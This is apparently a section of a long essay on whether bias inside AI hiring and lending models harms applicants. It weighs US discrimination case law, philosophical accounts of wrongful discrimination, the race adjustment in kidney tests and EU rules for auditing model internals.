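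The same audit could help the employer. Nobody can rerun a human manager's decision without the applicant's race, but the employer can resubmit the weak applicant's file under another name and show the court a score of 43. The employer could also erase the group information from the model's activations, although that might remove legitimate information too.

### Fair totals and true averages

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that an employer cannot defend a discriminatory step in its selection process by showing that its overall results are balanced. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years, but failed a written test they had to pass to keep the jobs. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. Roughly a month before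 trial, the state promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

The majority relied on a clause of Title VII that bars employers from classifying people in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities." Each plaintiff was entitled to compete on job-related criteria, and promoting other Black candidates did not make up for denying her that chance. The state therefore had to show that the test measured skills a supervisor needs. The majority conceded that a different clause, which bars refusing to hire someone because of race, might have supported the state if it had been the only clause.

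Justice Lewis Powell argued in his *Teal* dissent that if plaintiffs use group statistics to prove discrimination, employers should be allowed to use them in response. His objection would be stronger under the Justice Department's 2026 reading of disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, because the *Teal* majority accepted that a balanced workforce can sometimes be evidence against intent.

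The decision did change for the four plaintiffs in *Teal*, although the overall selection rates looked fair. The case therefore helps the borderline applicant if her employer points to its own overall rates. The strong applicant would have to extend the case beyond its facts, because it concerned a test that had shut people out. She could argue that a three-point penalty "tends to deprive" her of opportunities even though she passed this time.

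*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) involved accurate averages. The department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Because women live longer on average, their pensions cost more, so the department made them contribute 14.84% more each month than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay.

The department argued that women as a class got the difference back in longer pensions. The Supreme Court replied that Title VII protects individuals, and that many of these women would die earlier than the average man and get nothing back. Even a true generalization about a class did not justify treating a woman differently if it might not apply to her. The department also claimed that it was charging for longevity, not sex, but sex was the only predictor of longevity it had used. The Court noted that men's heavier smoking might explain part of the gap in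 life expectancy.

The women in *Manhart* did not get refunds, however. The Court thought pension administrators could reasonably have believed the practice was lawful, and it worried about the effect of sudden large liabilities on pension funds.

### Competing on an equal footing

Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), a builders' association challenged a city ordinance that reserved 10% of spending on city contracts for minority-owned businesses. An appeals court dismissed the case because the association had not shown that any member would have won a contract without the ordinance.

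The Supreme Court reversed. When a government makes a benefit harder for one group to obtain, the injury is "the inability to compete on an equal footing," whether or not a particular bidder would have won. The association needed to show only that its members were able and ready to bid and that a discriminatory policy kept them from bidding on equal terms.

If the employer in the example were a city, all three applicants could say that the penalty made the job harder for them to get. The ruling comes closest to recognizing unequal processing as an injury in itself. But it was about standing, the question of who may bring a case, and did not decide whether the ordinance was unconstitutional. The ordinance also sorted businesses openly, so finding the barrier did not require examining an internal mechanism.

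*Texas v. Lesage* (1999) limits what such a plaintiff can recover. François Daniel Lesage, a white immigrant from Africa, applied for a doctoral program in counseling psychology at the University of Texas. The program had 223 applicants for about 20 places and considered race at some stage of its review. It rejected Lesage. The university presented evidence that 73 applicants had both better grades and better test scores than he had, and that it would have rejected him even if it had not considered race.

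The appeals court considered this irrelevant, because Lesage might still have lost the chance to compete equally. The Supreme Court disagreed about damages. If a government body would undisputedly have made the same decision anyway, the applicant has no injury that warrants damages under the main federal civil rights statute for suing state officials. But someone seeking to stop an ongoing program needs to show only that it keeps them from competing on an equal footing.

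Whitman's *An Essay on Texas v. Lesage* calls the opinion "puzzling" but traces its same-decision rule to the 1970s, when the Court already assumed the rule covered equal protection cases. The weak applicant could therefore ask a court to make a public employer end the penalty if she planned to apply again, but she could not collect damages from the employer for a rejection that would have happened anyway.

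### Laws that require a different decision

The motivating-factor rule is an exception that Congress wrote for Title VII. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), a 54-year-old insurance employee said his company had reassigned him because of his age. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who alleges intentional age discrimination has to prove that age was a but-for cause. The employer never has to prove that it would have decided the same way, even if the plaintiff shows that age played some part. The weak applicant would therefore lose an age case of this kind outright. (*Gross* doesn't set the test for disparate-impact claims like the one against Workday.)

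The rule doesn't cover all of Title VII either. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Court held that employees who say they were punished for complaining about discrimination must prove but-for causation.

*Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) matters more for lending because it concerned Section 1981, an 1866 law that guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts, including loans. A Black-owned television company said Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. The Court held unanimously that the company had to show that Comcast would have treated it differently but for race. A mortgage applicant who sued under this law would need the same proof. Race need not be the only cause, but removing it has to make a difference.

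Comcast argued that Section 1981 protects only the outcome, meaning whether someone gets a contract. The television company argued that it also protects the process of seeking one. The Court left this question open because the company had to prove but-for causation under either reading. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg rejected Comcast's view in a separate opinion, pointing out that it would let a lender require one reference letter from white borrowers and five from Black borrowers, as long as the final decision ignored race.

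On Ginsburg's reading, the extra letters are the injury, and race is their but-for cause. The strong applicant could try the same argument about the three points she would have kept but for race. But writing to five referees takes effort, and the borrower knows she has to do it. A lower score does not harm the applicant unless someone acts on it.

### How much harm is enough?

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is the best precedent for defending a company whose model merely contains something objectionable. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It checked only first and last names, so thousands of innocent people had a "potential match" alert in their files. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a dealer refused to sell him a car.

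Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the relevant months, and the Supreme Court agreed that they had suffered a concrete harm similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their internal files, but nobody outside the company had received it. The Court held by five votes to four that they could not sue in federal court, comparing their files to a defamatory letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer.

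The *TransUnion* majority accepted that a risk of future harm can justify an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial enough, but held that the risk alone did not entitle these plaintiffs to damages. It also cited discriminatory treatment as an example of an intangible injury that Congress can make grounds for a lawsuit. *TransUnion* is therefore a strong defense against a claim about what a model encodes, but a much weaker one once the encoded information affects how the model treats someone. The ruling applies only to federal courts, and states can let people sue in their own courts without the same kind of injury.

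*Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) falls between the two sets of cases because it requires a plaintiff to show actual harm, but the harm can be small. Jatonya Muldrow was a police sergeant in her department's intelligence division until a new commander replaced her with a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost her take-home car, her FBI credentials and her regular weekday schedule. The lower courts rejected her claim because they did not consider these losses significant.

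The Supreme Court held that Title VII requires "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but not significant harm. This revived a type of claim that courts had often dismissed, such as a shipping worker's claim over being moved to nights only. OnLabor's *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* places the Court's standard between that of most appeals courts, which had required serious harm, and that of the D.C. Circuit, which had required only a discriminatory transfer.

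Justice Brett Kavanaugh preferred the D.C. Circuit's approach, writing that "the discrimination is harm." Even he required a change in pay, terms, conditions or privileges, which a transfer always involves. Justice Samuel Alito wrote of the majority's standard, "I have no idea what this means," and predicted that lower courts would keep deciding cases much as before.

*Muldrow* concerned someone who already had a job, so courts would have to extend it to cover applicants. If they did, the strong applicant would have a claim whenever her lower score had even a minor practical effect, such as a later interview or a lower starting salary. In the study by Keita and colleagues, salary estimates were higher for male versions of a résumé. An employer that set pay by such estimates would cause a harm that *Muldrow* plainly covers, even if it hired everyone involved. The strong applicant would have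 little basis for a claim if the employer discarded the scores after deciding who passed.

### Applying the cases to the five internal differences

None of these cases concerned a model's activations, so applying them to a model is an argument by analogy.

A plaintiff has almost no basis for a claim if a model encodes group information but doesn't use it. If the information has no effect on any score, race is not a factor in the decision, and nobody competes on unequal terms. The unused information resembles the misleading alerts in *TransUnion*, which the Court compared to an unsent letter, although a model's guess about race is often right. Title VII doesn't forbid employers to know an applicant's race, which recruiters usually learn in interviews.

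The law would probably treat latent dependence as a risk, so the plaintiff would have to ask for an injunction and show that the harm was imminent. A job applicant could plausibly argue this if the employer was about to use a prompt like the realistic ones with which Karvonen and Marks exposed gaps. She could not base that argument on extreme steering like that in the mortgage study, because no real application would reproduce it.

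Some latent dependence already affects scores. The three-point penalty, for example, would make the strong applicant fail if the employer raised its cut-off to 76. She could argue against a public employer that she is already competing on an unequal footing. If the employer were private, she would probably have to wait until she lost something because of the penalty, or argue that it already tends to deprive her of opportunities.

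**Offsetting dependence.** The legal result depends on where the effects of unequal processing cancel out. If they cancel only across applicants, the average gap is zero, but the model still rejects some Black applicants because of a name. *Manhart* is the best precedent for those applicants, because the Court refused to excuse the treatment of individuals on the ground that the classes were balanced. *Teal* also supports them, because the Court said an employer can't discriminate against some employees "merely because he favorably treats other members" of their group. But *Teal* would help them as a disparate impact precedent only if some identifiable step produced a gap between the groups.

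If the penalty and the bonus cancel within every application, each person gets exactly the score they would have had under another name. A plaintiff could make only a weak argument under *Teal* that the two are separate discriminatory steps and that the bonus doesn't excuse the penalty. The test in *Teal* excluded people before the state could make up for it, while a penalty inside the model excludes nobody if the bonus is applied before the model produces the score. The argument would be stronger against a system of separate models in which the first rejected applicants and the second favored those who remained.

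*Manhart* is most inconvenient for developers when a model's dependence on a protected trait makes its decisions more accurate for each group. An employer might show that its model predicts job performance better for both women and men when it treats career breaks differently by sex. The department in *Manhart* also had accurate pension figures, but the Court still ruled against it. A woman rejected because of a pattern that holds for most women could argue that it did not hold for her. One difference from *Manhart* is that the department wrote sex into its rule, whereas the employer may not have known that its model used sex. *Manhart* also interpreted Title VII, which covers jobs but not loans.

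**Dependence that worsens decisions for one group.** Plaintiffs have their best case here, because a model that makes more mistakes about older women will normally reject some who should have passed. The employer might reply that the model became more accurate overall, as happened in the sleep apnea example from Suriyakumar and colleagues. This is another bottom-line defense, and *Teal* and *Manhart* both give reasons to reject it. In a disparate-impact case, poor accuracy for the plaintiff's group would also undermine the employer's claim that the practice is job-related. If the mistakes change no decisions, the plaintiff is in the same position as the strong or weak applicant.

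### Where the analogy breaks down

The main difficulty in applying the 1991 rule to a model is the word "motivating." Congress wrote the rule for managers with mixed reasons, such as one who turns a woman down partly for her manner and partly for her sex. A model can give weight to sex, but it has no reasons in that sense. A plaintiff could argue that the statute requires only that sex contributed to an employment practice, and that the model's scoring is such a practice. An employer would answer that the rule sets the standard of causation for intentional discrimination, so the plaintiff must still prove intent.

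The employer's answer seems stronger, at least if it didn't know about the penalty. As in any disparate-treatment case, the weak applicant's claim would be stronger with evidence that someone had read an audit describing the penalty and left the model in place.

A separate problem with steering is that it shows what would happen if someone altered the model's activations, while a court wants to know what affected a particular decision. Even if a small change to the activations turns an acceptance into a rejection, that doesn't show that race lowered any actual applicant's score.

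Patching comes closer to the legal test. If patching in activations from the same file under a White-associated name raised the weak applicant's score from 40 to 43, that would be evidence that the name contributed to her score. But resubmitting the file under the other name would show the same thing with less work and be easier to explain to a jury. Internal evidence adds more in disputes over proxies, where there may be no single signal to change.

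Rerunning the model also can't settle what the *employer* would have done. If a recruiter reads the scores before choosing, removing the penalty changes the score the recruiter sees, but someone must still determine what the recruiter would have decided.

A plaintiff would also need to get the evidence admitted. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges screen expert testimony by asking, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists in the field accept it. A matched-pair test of a model should do well on these questions. An expert who relied on a steering test would face harder cross-examination, because in criminal trial experiments by Cyberey and colleagues, the test indicated the opposite of how the models actually treated Black defendants.

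## When does an internal difference harm someone?

An internal difference harms someone when it leads to a worse decision about them or exposes them to a real risk of one. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also wrong someone, meaning give them a justified complaint, when the decision about them stays the same. A landlord who secretly searches a tenant's flat and disturbs nothing wrongs the tenant without harming them, because the tenant is no worse off.

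In the three-point example, the employer's model took three points off the strong applicant's score because of her name, and she still passed with 75. Suppose the employer then deletes the score, so that it never affects her pay or anything else. People disagree about whether she has a complaint and, if so, against whom.

### Is anyone wronged if nobody is worse off?

On harm-based accounts, discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, one of the main defenders of this view, gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*. He also counts the harm that builds up when many small acts keep a group at a disadvantage. On this view, the penalty harmed the borderline applicant, who failed because of it, but not the strong one.

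Critics reply with a case called Harmless Termination. A man fires a woman because he dislikes women, but convincingly blames her work. She finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his real reason, and women in general are no worse off. Many people still think he wronged her.

Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the man has a bad character, but that this doesn't make the act itself wrong. Richard Arneson, another defender of harm-based accounts, suggests that a rule against discrimination prevents more harm if people follow it even when a particular act seems harmless. Neither reply helps the strong applicant much. The first doesn't apply to a model, because a model has no character to condemn. Arneson's rule would give the employer a reason to remove the penalty, because employers may misjudge which penalties will stay harmless. But a rule against every internal difference would also forbid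 differences that help people, so it could do more harm than it prevented.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a local disadvantage, which affects one part of someone's life, from a global one, which leaves them worse off overall. The woman in Harmless Termination suffered a local disadvantage because she lost her job, even though her life went better afterward. The strong applicant lost only points on a score that no longer exists. Someone could therefore believe that the man wronged the woman and still deny that anyone wronged the applicant.

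The size of an effect matters too. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, compares two deliberately artificial models:

$$\text{Score}_1 = 100x_1 + 2g \qquad\qquad \text{Score}_2 = 100x_1 + 5000x_3$$

Here $x_1$ is an ordinary feature between 0 and 1, $g$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and $x_3$ is a feature between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for women. The first model uses gender directly, but gender can move the score by only 2 points and may never change a decision. The second model doesn't take gender as an input, but $x_3$ nearly determines its score. If discrimination is worse the more it affects people, an auditor should worry more about the second model.

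Thomsen uses this example in arguing against the common assumption that direct discrimination is worse than indirect discrimination. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen go further in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, arguing that some important cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third category. If they are right, deciding which legal label fits a proxy won't settle how serious the wrong is.

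### Can a model disrespect someone?

Other accounts hold that discrimination is wrong because of how someone makes a decision, so they might seem to support auditing mechanisms. Benjamin Eidelson argued in 2015 that discrimination is wrong when a decision-maker fails to give a person's interests the weight they deserve. On this view, the man in Harmless Termination wronged the woman by treating her sex as a reason to discount her interests, even though she ended up with a better job.

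The disrespect account is hard to apply to a model, because a model doesn't weigh anyone's interests. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, accepts that predictive algorithms have no positive or negative attitudes toward the people they assess. He objects instead to the effects of using them. When inequality follows lines such as race, employers learn to expect less of the disadvantaged group, so its members have less reason to invest in skills, which confirms the expectation. His objection would apply even if an all-knowing employer picked the candidates who would perform best, as long as they were disproportionately white and male. So a leading defender of the disrespect account relies on outcomes when the decision-maker is an algorithm. That argument gives an auditor a reason to compare selection rates, but not to worry about three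 points that change no result.

Deborah Hellman avoids the problem of attitudes by arguing that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether an act demeans depends on what it expresses in a society with a particular history, regardless of what the person doing it had in mind. That person must also have power over the one they demean, as an employer does over an applicant. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies this account to algorithms and holds that a distinction can be demeaning even if the people affected don't see it that way.

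Still, it is unclear what a pattern in a model's activations expresses if nobody has looked at it. If an auditor reports that the model marks down Black-associated names, an employer that reads the report and keeps the model would be telling Black applicants that they matter less. On Hellman's account, the same computation might therefore become demeaning after an audit.

This suggests that it is the company that wrongs people. Thomsen separates an employer's choice of a model from what the model does. An employer who adds gender to a hiring model to exclude women discriminates in choosing it, but the model works exactly as it would if the employer had added gender without thinking.

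A company can also fail people without meaning to. Sophia Moreau argues that someone who carelessly imposes an unjustified disadvantage on a group disrespects its members by not giving their interests enough thought. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they make decisions about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. The strong applicant could complain that her employer never checked whether its model would assess her application properly. She could make this complaint even if she had lost nothing, but it would be weak against an employer that had tested the model carefully and missed the penalty.

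A broader objection is that machines shouldn't make such decisions at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Linda Eggert's argument that machines lack "moral receptiveness," the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. Even if that is a good objection to automated hiring, it applies equally to a model that processes every group the same way, so it isn't a reason to object to internal differences in particular.

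### Can a belief wrong someone?

A model that encodes race without using it might still wrong people if beliefs alone can do so. Basu (2018) argues in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* that people wrong others through what they believe about them, as well as through what they do. In one example, someone believes that a person tips badly because of their race. Basu argues that this belief can be wrong even if the person does tip badly. In an unjust society, the evidence may support many objectionable beliefs, so being accurate does not fully justify a belief.

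In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"), Enoch and Spectre deny that beliefs alone can wrong anyone. Someone who commits a fallacy has made a mistake, but typically owes nobody an apology for it. Something that accompanies the belief may wrong a person instead. For example, a waiter who expects a bad tip might serve the customer slowly or dwell on the thought with contempt.

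Even if Basu is right about people, the argument is hard to extend to models. A probe may show only that a model represents a name as typical of Black Americans, which is closer to noticing someone's race than to thinking badly of them, and noticing isn't a wrong. An internal link between race and the risk of default would be a better candidate, but an auditor would still have to show that the link amounts to a belief about the applicant and that the model can owe her anything. The argument is therefore a weak basis for condemning information that a model never uses.

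A more practical version of the argument is based on risk. Someone who holds a discriminatory belief is more likely to act on it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that being exposed to this risk is itself a disadvantage. The same reasoning could apply to latent dependence without any claim about what models believe.

### How many people does a latent dependence put at risk?

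Suppose 100,000 people from one group apply to a lender whose model treats them fairly under its usual instructions. One department rewrites the instructions, and 2% of these applications go through the new version, which lowers the group's approval rate by 10 percentage points. With $N$ for the number of applicants, $q$ for the share affected and $d$ for the drop in approvals, the number of loans lost is:

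$$N \times q \times d = 100{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 200$$

At least 200 people lose loans. More do if the new instructions also lead the model to approve some people it would otherwise have refused, because those approvals offset further losses. The lender could easily miss these losses, since the group's approval rate falls by only 0.2 points.

The 2% could also be the chance that the lender switches *all* its applications to the new instructions. Then there is a 98% chance that nobody loses a loan and a 2% chance that 10,000 people do. The average is still 200 people losing loans, but the two risks call for different precautions. The lender should find and fix the new version if a few applications always go through it, but if the lender might switch every application at once, it should test the new instructions before adopting them.

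People who think risk is itself a disadvantage would say all 100,000 applicants have a small complaint against the lender. Others would say the lender harmed only those who lost loans. The disagreement affects who deserves an apology or compensation, but either view gives the lender a reason to act.

The hardest number to estimate is $q$, because experiments can show how much a model's decisions change under particular conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. To estimate it, an auditor would need the company's own records of, for example, how often it changes its prompts or cut-offs. The realistic prompts in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study are useful for estimating $d$, but the extreme steering in the mortgage study is not.

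A fix can also do harm. Suppose erasing group information would prevent all 200 losses but also remove some legitimate information, so that another 500 of the 100,000 applicants were wrongly denied loans. On a harm-based account, the lender should look for another solution, such as banning the new instructions. Someone who thinks the model's dependence on group information is disrespectful might accept a small loss of accuracy to remove it, though probably not if the added errors fell on the same group.

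### Which information do people think it is fair to use?

Surveys show that people care about more than the result. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people whether it was fair for a court to use various kinds of information to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They also asked about eight properties of each kind of information, such as its relevance, its reliability and whether defendants had any choice about it. From a person's views on these properties, the researchers could predict with over 85% accuracy whether that person would call using the information fair.

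In a related paper from the same year, the researchers asked whether using a feature would still be fair if it made predictions more accurate, or if it widened the gap between groups. People's views about process can depend on such outcomes. These studies concerned features that people can understand, such as a defendant's criminal record. An auditor can't ask the public whether it is fair to use a direction in a model's activations without first explaining what the direction represents, which is often uncertain.

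People may also judge models too gently. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* attributes the weaker outrage to the belief that machines lack prejudiced motives. That reaction is partly reasonable on a disrespect account, but it is a mistake on a harm-based account, because an applicant rejected by a machine is no better off than one rejected by a person. It would also be a mistake to blame a company too little for choosing the machine and failing to test it.

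### When should a model treat groups differently?

A model can treat groups differently without treating any of them badly. Thomsen calls this discriminating *between* groups, as opposed to discriminating *against* one. A gym with separate but equally good showers for men and women discriminates between them. If the men's showers are better, it discriminates against women.

Thomsen's main example is a model that diagnoses a dangerous disease. It uses gender and ethnicity because the risk varies with both, and doctors treat everyone whose estimated risk is above the same threshold. If the extra information makes the diagnoses more accurate for everyone, nobody is worse off. Thomsen then imagines the same model in a society that kills women and ethnic minorities who test positive. The model makes identical predictions in both cases, so an auditor who examines only the model can't tell whether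 people use those predictions to treat patients or to kill them.

The example applies less well to lending, where more accurate predictions would make a risky applicant worse off even if they benefited the lender and other borrowers.

Berk Ustun, Yang Liu and David Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, give a method for deciding when to build separate models. Each group has to do at least as well with its own model as with a shared one or another group's, the same test that Suriyakumar and colleagues later used. Here is an invented example:

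| Error rate | Shared model | Model for men | Model for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 20% | 19% | 27% |
| **Women** | 30% | 35% | 22% |

Using the shared model to treat everyone alike would harm both groups. It would make eight more mistakes for every 100 women and one more for every 100 men than separate models would. An auditor who treated every dependence on sex as a fault would still recommend the shared model.

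Brian Hedden's view of fairness, described in *Algorithmic Fairness*, gives another reason to process groups differently. Hedden thinks a risk score should mean the same thing for every group, so 20% of the people given a 20% risk of default should default, whichever group they are in. If career breaks predict default differently for women and men, a model that ignores sex may violate this standard. Robert Long goes further, arguing that fairness can require a different cut-off for each group when mistakes harm one group more than another. Different cut-offs are harder to defend to the people affected, because two people with the same risk could receive different decisions. The law may forbid either approach even where the moral case for it is good.

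### Do language models know when group differences matter?

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Angelina Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of questions whose fair answer sometimes depends on the group. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used part of it to study why models do badly. One question is whether there should be an effort to increase the share of Black or white Americans among college teachers. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented in the job. For sewing machine operators, the answer is neither group, because the researchers consider representation relatively balanced.

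Zhang and colleagues suspected that models fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They asked ten models to decide whether group membership should matter before answering each question. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, this method scored best against four other ways of prompting on questions that call for different treatment.

The researchers also searched seven of the models for neurons linked to treating groups differently or equally. In six models, the equal-treatment neurons were more active in over 70% of scenarios with an ordinary prompt. Switching off the neurons linked to different treatment lowered scores on questions that required different treatment by about 17% on average. An auditor who considered every group difference a defect might therefore remove something the model needs to answer correctly.

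But the evidence that models can identify when differences matter is weak. Half of the questions about occupations called for equal treatment, yet Llama-3-8B answered in its first step that group membership should matter in all of them. A model that always chooses different treatment can do well on questions that require it while failing the rest. On two of the four datasets, giving models the wrong answer to the first step had little effect on their final scores. The two-step prompt may have led some models to replace one simple rule with another.

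The benchmark's answers also depend on moral judgments that many people would dispute. Someone could agree that Black Americans are underrepresented among college teachers and still oppose efforts directed at one racial group. A model may therefore score low because its answers reflect a different view of fairness, not because it failed to detect a relevant difference.

### The dispute over race in kidney tests

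Kidney medicine offers a publicly debated example of group-specific processing. Doctors use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 equation widely used in US laboratories multiplied this estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher average creatinine at the same measured kidney function.

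Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level. If the equation gives 18 for the patient who isn't Black, it gives 20.9 for the Black patient. In the United States, adults can start earning time on the transplant waiting list when their estimate is 20 or below, so only the first patient qualifies.

Removing the multiplier did not simply remove an error. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021) compared equations with direct measurements of kidney function, in milliliters per minute adjusted for body size:

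| Equation | Typical error for Black participants | Typical error for other participants |
|---|---|---|
| **2009 equation with race** | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| **2009 equation without the multiplier** | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| **New equation fitted without race** | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation is about as far off for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. Which error is worse depends on how doctors use the estimate. One that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce the dose. A task force of US kidney specialists and patients recommended the new equation in 2021. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to restore waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the old equation.

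On a harm-based account, the decision depends on how many patients each error hurts and how badly. Critics also objected that the old equation treated a social category as a biological fact, which is closer to Hellman's concern. The task force encouraged wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both substances was more accurate than either creatinine equation without race, and left smaller differences between groups. Adding cystatin C therefore reduced the need to choose between accuracy and leaving race out.

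Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson argued in 2024 that adjusting for race can help when medical records are less reliable for one group. If doctors have recorded fewer of Black patients' family illnesses, for instance, a blank entry is weaker evidence about a Black patient's risk. A model that ignored race would treat a blank entry the same way for everyone, and would make more mistakes about Black patients.

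### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor who finds an internal difference can ask these questions in order:

1. **Is the information used?** If altering it has no effect on the model's scores, it isn't harming anyone now.
2. **Does it change anyone's decision?** The auditor should look at individuals as well as averages, and count effects such as a higher interest rate or a lower place on a shortlist.
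3. **Could it change a decision under plausible conditions?** These include a stricter cut-off, a new prompt or a different mix of applicants, but not a push to the activations that no real application would produce.
4. **Is the use justified?** The auditor should ask whether each group does at least as well as it would without the difference, whether a better measurement could replace group membership, and what the people who lose could reasonably object to.

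The first three questions are factual, and the auditor can use their answers to judge how much depends on the last question, which is moral. Even if the information changes decisions, the third question still matters because other conditions could make the effect much larger.

| Internal difference | Is it used? | Does it change a decision? | Could it? | What bears on whether it is justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
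| **Encoded but unused** | No | No | Only if the model changes so that it uses the information | There is no use to justify |
| **Latent dependence** | Not always in ordinary use | No | Yes | The size of the risk and the cost of removing it |
| **Offsetting dependence** | Yes | Yes, if the effects cancel only on average; no, if they cancel for each person | Yes, if something upsets the balance | Whether the people who lose can accept that others gain |
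| **More accurate for each group** | Yes, once active | Usually | Yes | Whether people want accuracy, and whether a better measurement exists |
| **Worse for one group** | Yes, once active | Usually | Yes | Whether anything could make up for the extra mistakes |

On both harm-based and disrespect accounts, applicants have little to complain about if a model never uses the information. Only someone who thinks that models have beliefs, and that beliefs alone can wrong people, would object strongly. People who hold these views also mostly agree that a company should reduce a serious latent risk. But those who emphasize consideration would blame a company that never looked for the problem, even if the risk turned out to be tiny.

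The harm-based account and Eidelson's account disagree most about effects that cancel for each person. Suppose a model takes three points off for a Black-associated name and adds three points elsewhere in the same application. On a harm-based account, the only problem is that the balance might not last. On Eidelson's account, the origin of the effects matters. A company that deliberately penalized Black applicants and then added a bonus to hide it from auditors would have disrespected them. If both effects arose by accident in training, nobody weighed the applicants' interests wrongly, unless the company was careless.

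The accounts also disagree about how much it matters if a model becomes more accurate for every group. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, this would generally count in the model's favor if the groups actually benefit. Hellman could object to a model that sorts people by race in a demeaning way, even if every group received better predictions. For Basu, accuracy wouldn't excuse a racist belief, although it is doubtful that a model has one.

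Extra mistakes about one group are hard to defend on any of these accounts, but for different reasons. In the sleep apnea example, where the model made extra mistakes about older women and younger men, Lippert-Rasmussen would give more weight to the mistakes about whichever group was already worse off. Eidelson would ask whether the people who approved the model had taken both groups' interests as seriously as everyone else's.

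## How could audits of internal mechanisms be standardized?

No known bias standard currently requires auditors to examine a model's internals. European standards bodies are drafting a bias standard, and Tripathy and Buckmann have proposed that regulators test a model's internals as well as its decisions. A standard for internal tests would have to specify how auditors find information about group membership inside the model, how far they may alter it, and what result counts as a failure.

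### What current rules and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyze CVs or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, in force since July 27 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope says they will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products.

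The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should help auditors, who need to know some people's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups.

Tripathy and Buckmann cite Article 10 to argue that fair outputs are not enough. Article 10 gives their argument limited support because it concerns data sets, and a company could examine its data thoroughly without recording a model's activations.

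Companies will get more detailed instructions from harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the first, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, expects it to help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair, but warns that weak transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about transparency in how the standards are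 written.

Several other documents are voluntary:

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024)** | Ways to reduce unwanted bias in systems that classify people or predict a number, from data collection through to use |
| **IEEE 7003-2024** | A process for working out whom a system might treat unfairly and recording decisions about bias |
| **NIST Special Publication 1270 (2022)** | Sources of bias in institutions, in people and in data |
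| **NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023)** | General risk management, including a step in which organizations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results |

These documents largely leave the choice of test to the organization. A company could include a steering test in its own evaluation, but the result would be hard to compare with another company's.

Regulators can also act without internal evidence. Napolitano describes how the Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator found Facebook's system for delivering job ads discriminatory. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into differences in which ads men and women saw.

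### Testing decisions and internals together

Tripathy and Buckmann propose two kinds of tests. The first is an ordinary audit of decisions. In the second, a regulator would require the vendor to extract difference vectors for race, gender and age, add them at the model layers where decisions are most sensitive, and show that outcomes don't systematically change. Tripathy and Buckmann would also require a model to stay fair when someone writes hostile instructions, trains it further or modifies its architecture.

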